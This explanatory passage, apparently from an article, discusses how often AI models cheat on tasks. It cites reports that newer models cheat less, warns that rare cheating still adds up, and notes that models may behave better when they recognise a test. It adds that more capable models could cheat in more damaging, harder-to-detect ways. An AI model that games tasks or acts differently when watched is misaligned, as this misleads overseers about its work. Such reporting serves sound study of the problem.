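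A more recent report, described in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that is right, making models more capable doesn't inevitably make them cheat often.

Still, a model that cheated on 1% of its tasks would cheat 100 times in 10,000, and the rate may rise on harder tasks, as it did in Thaman's benchmark. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, as Järviniemi and colleagues suspected of Anthropic's newer models.

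A falling rate of cheating also doesn't guarantee less harm. AISI warns that cheating could have worse consequences even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models can find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. If a new model cheats a tenth as often as the old one, but each hack does 20 times as much damage on average, total harm doubles.
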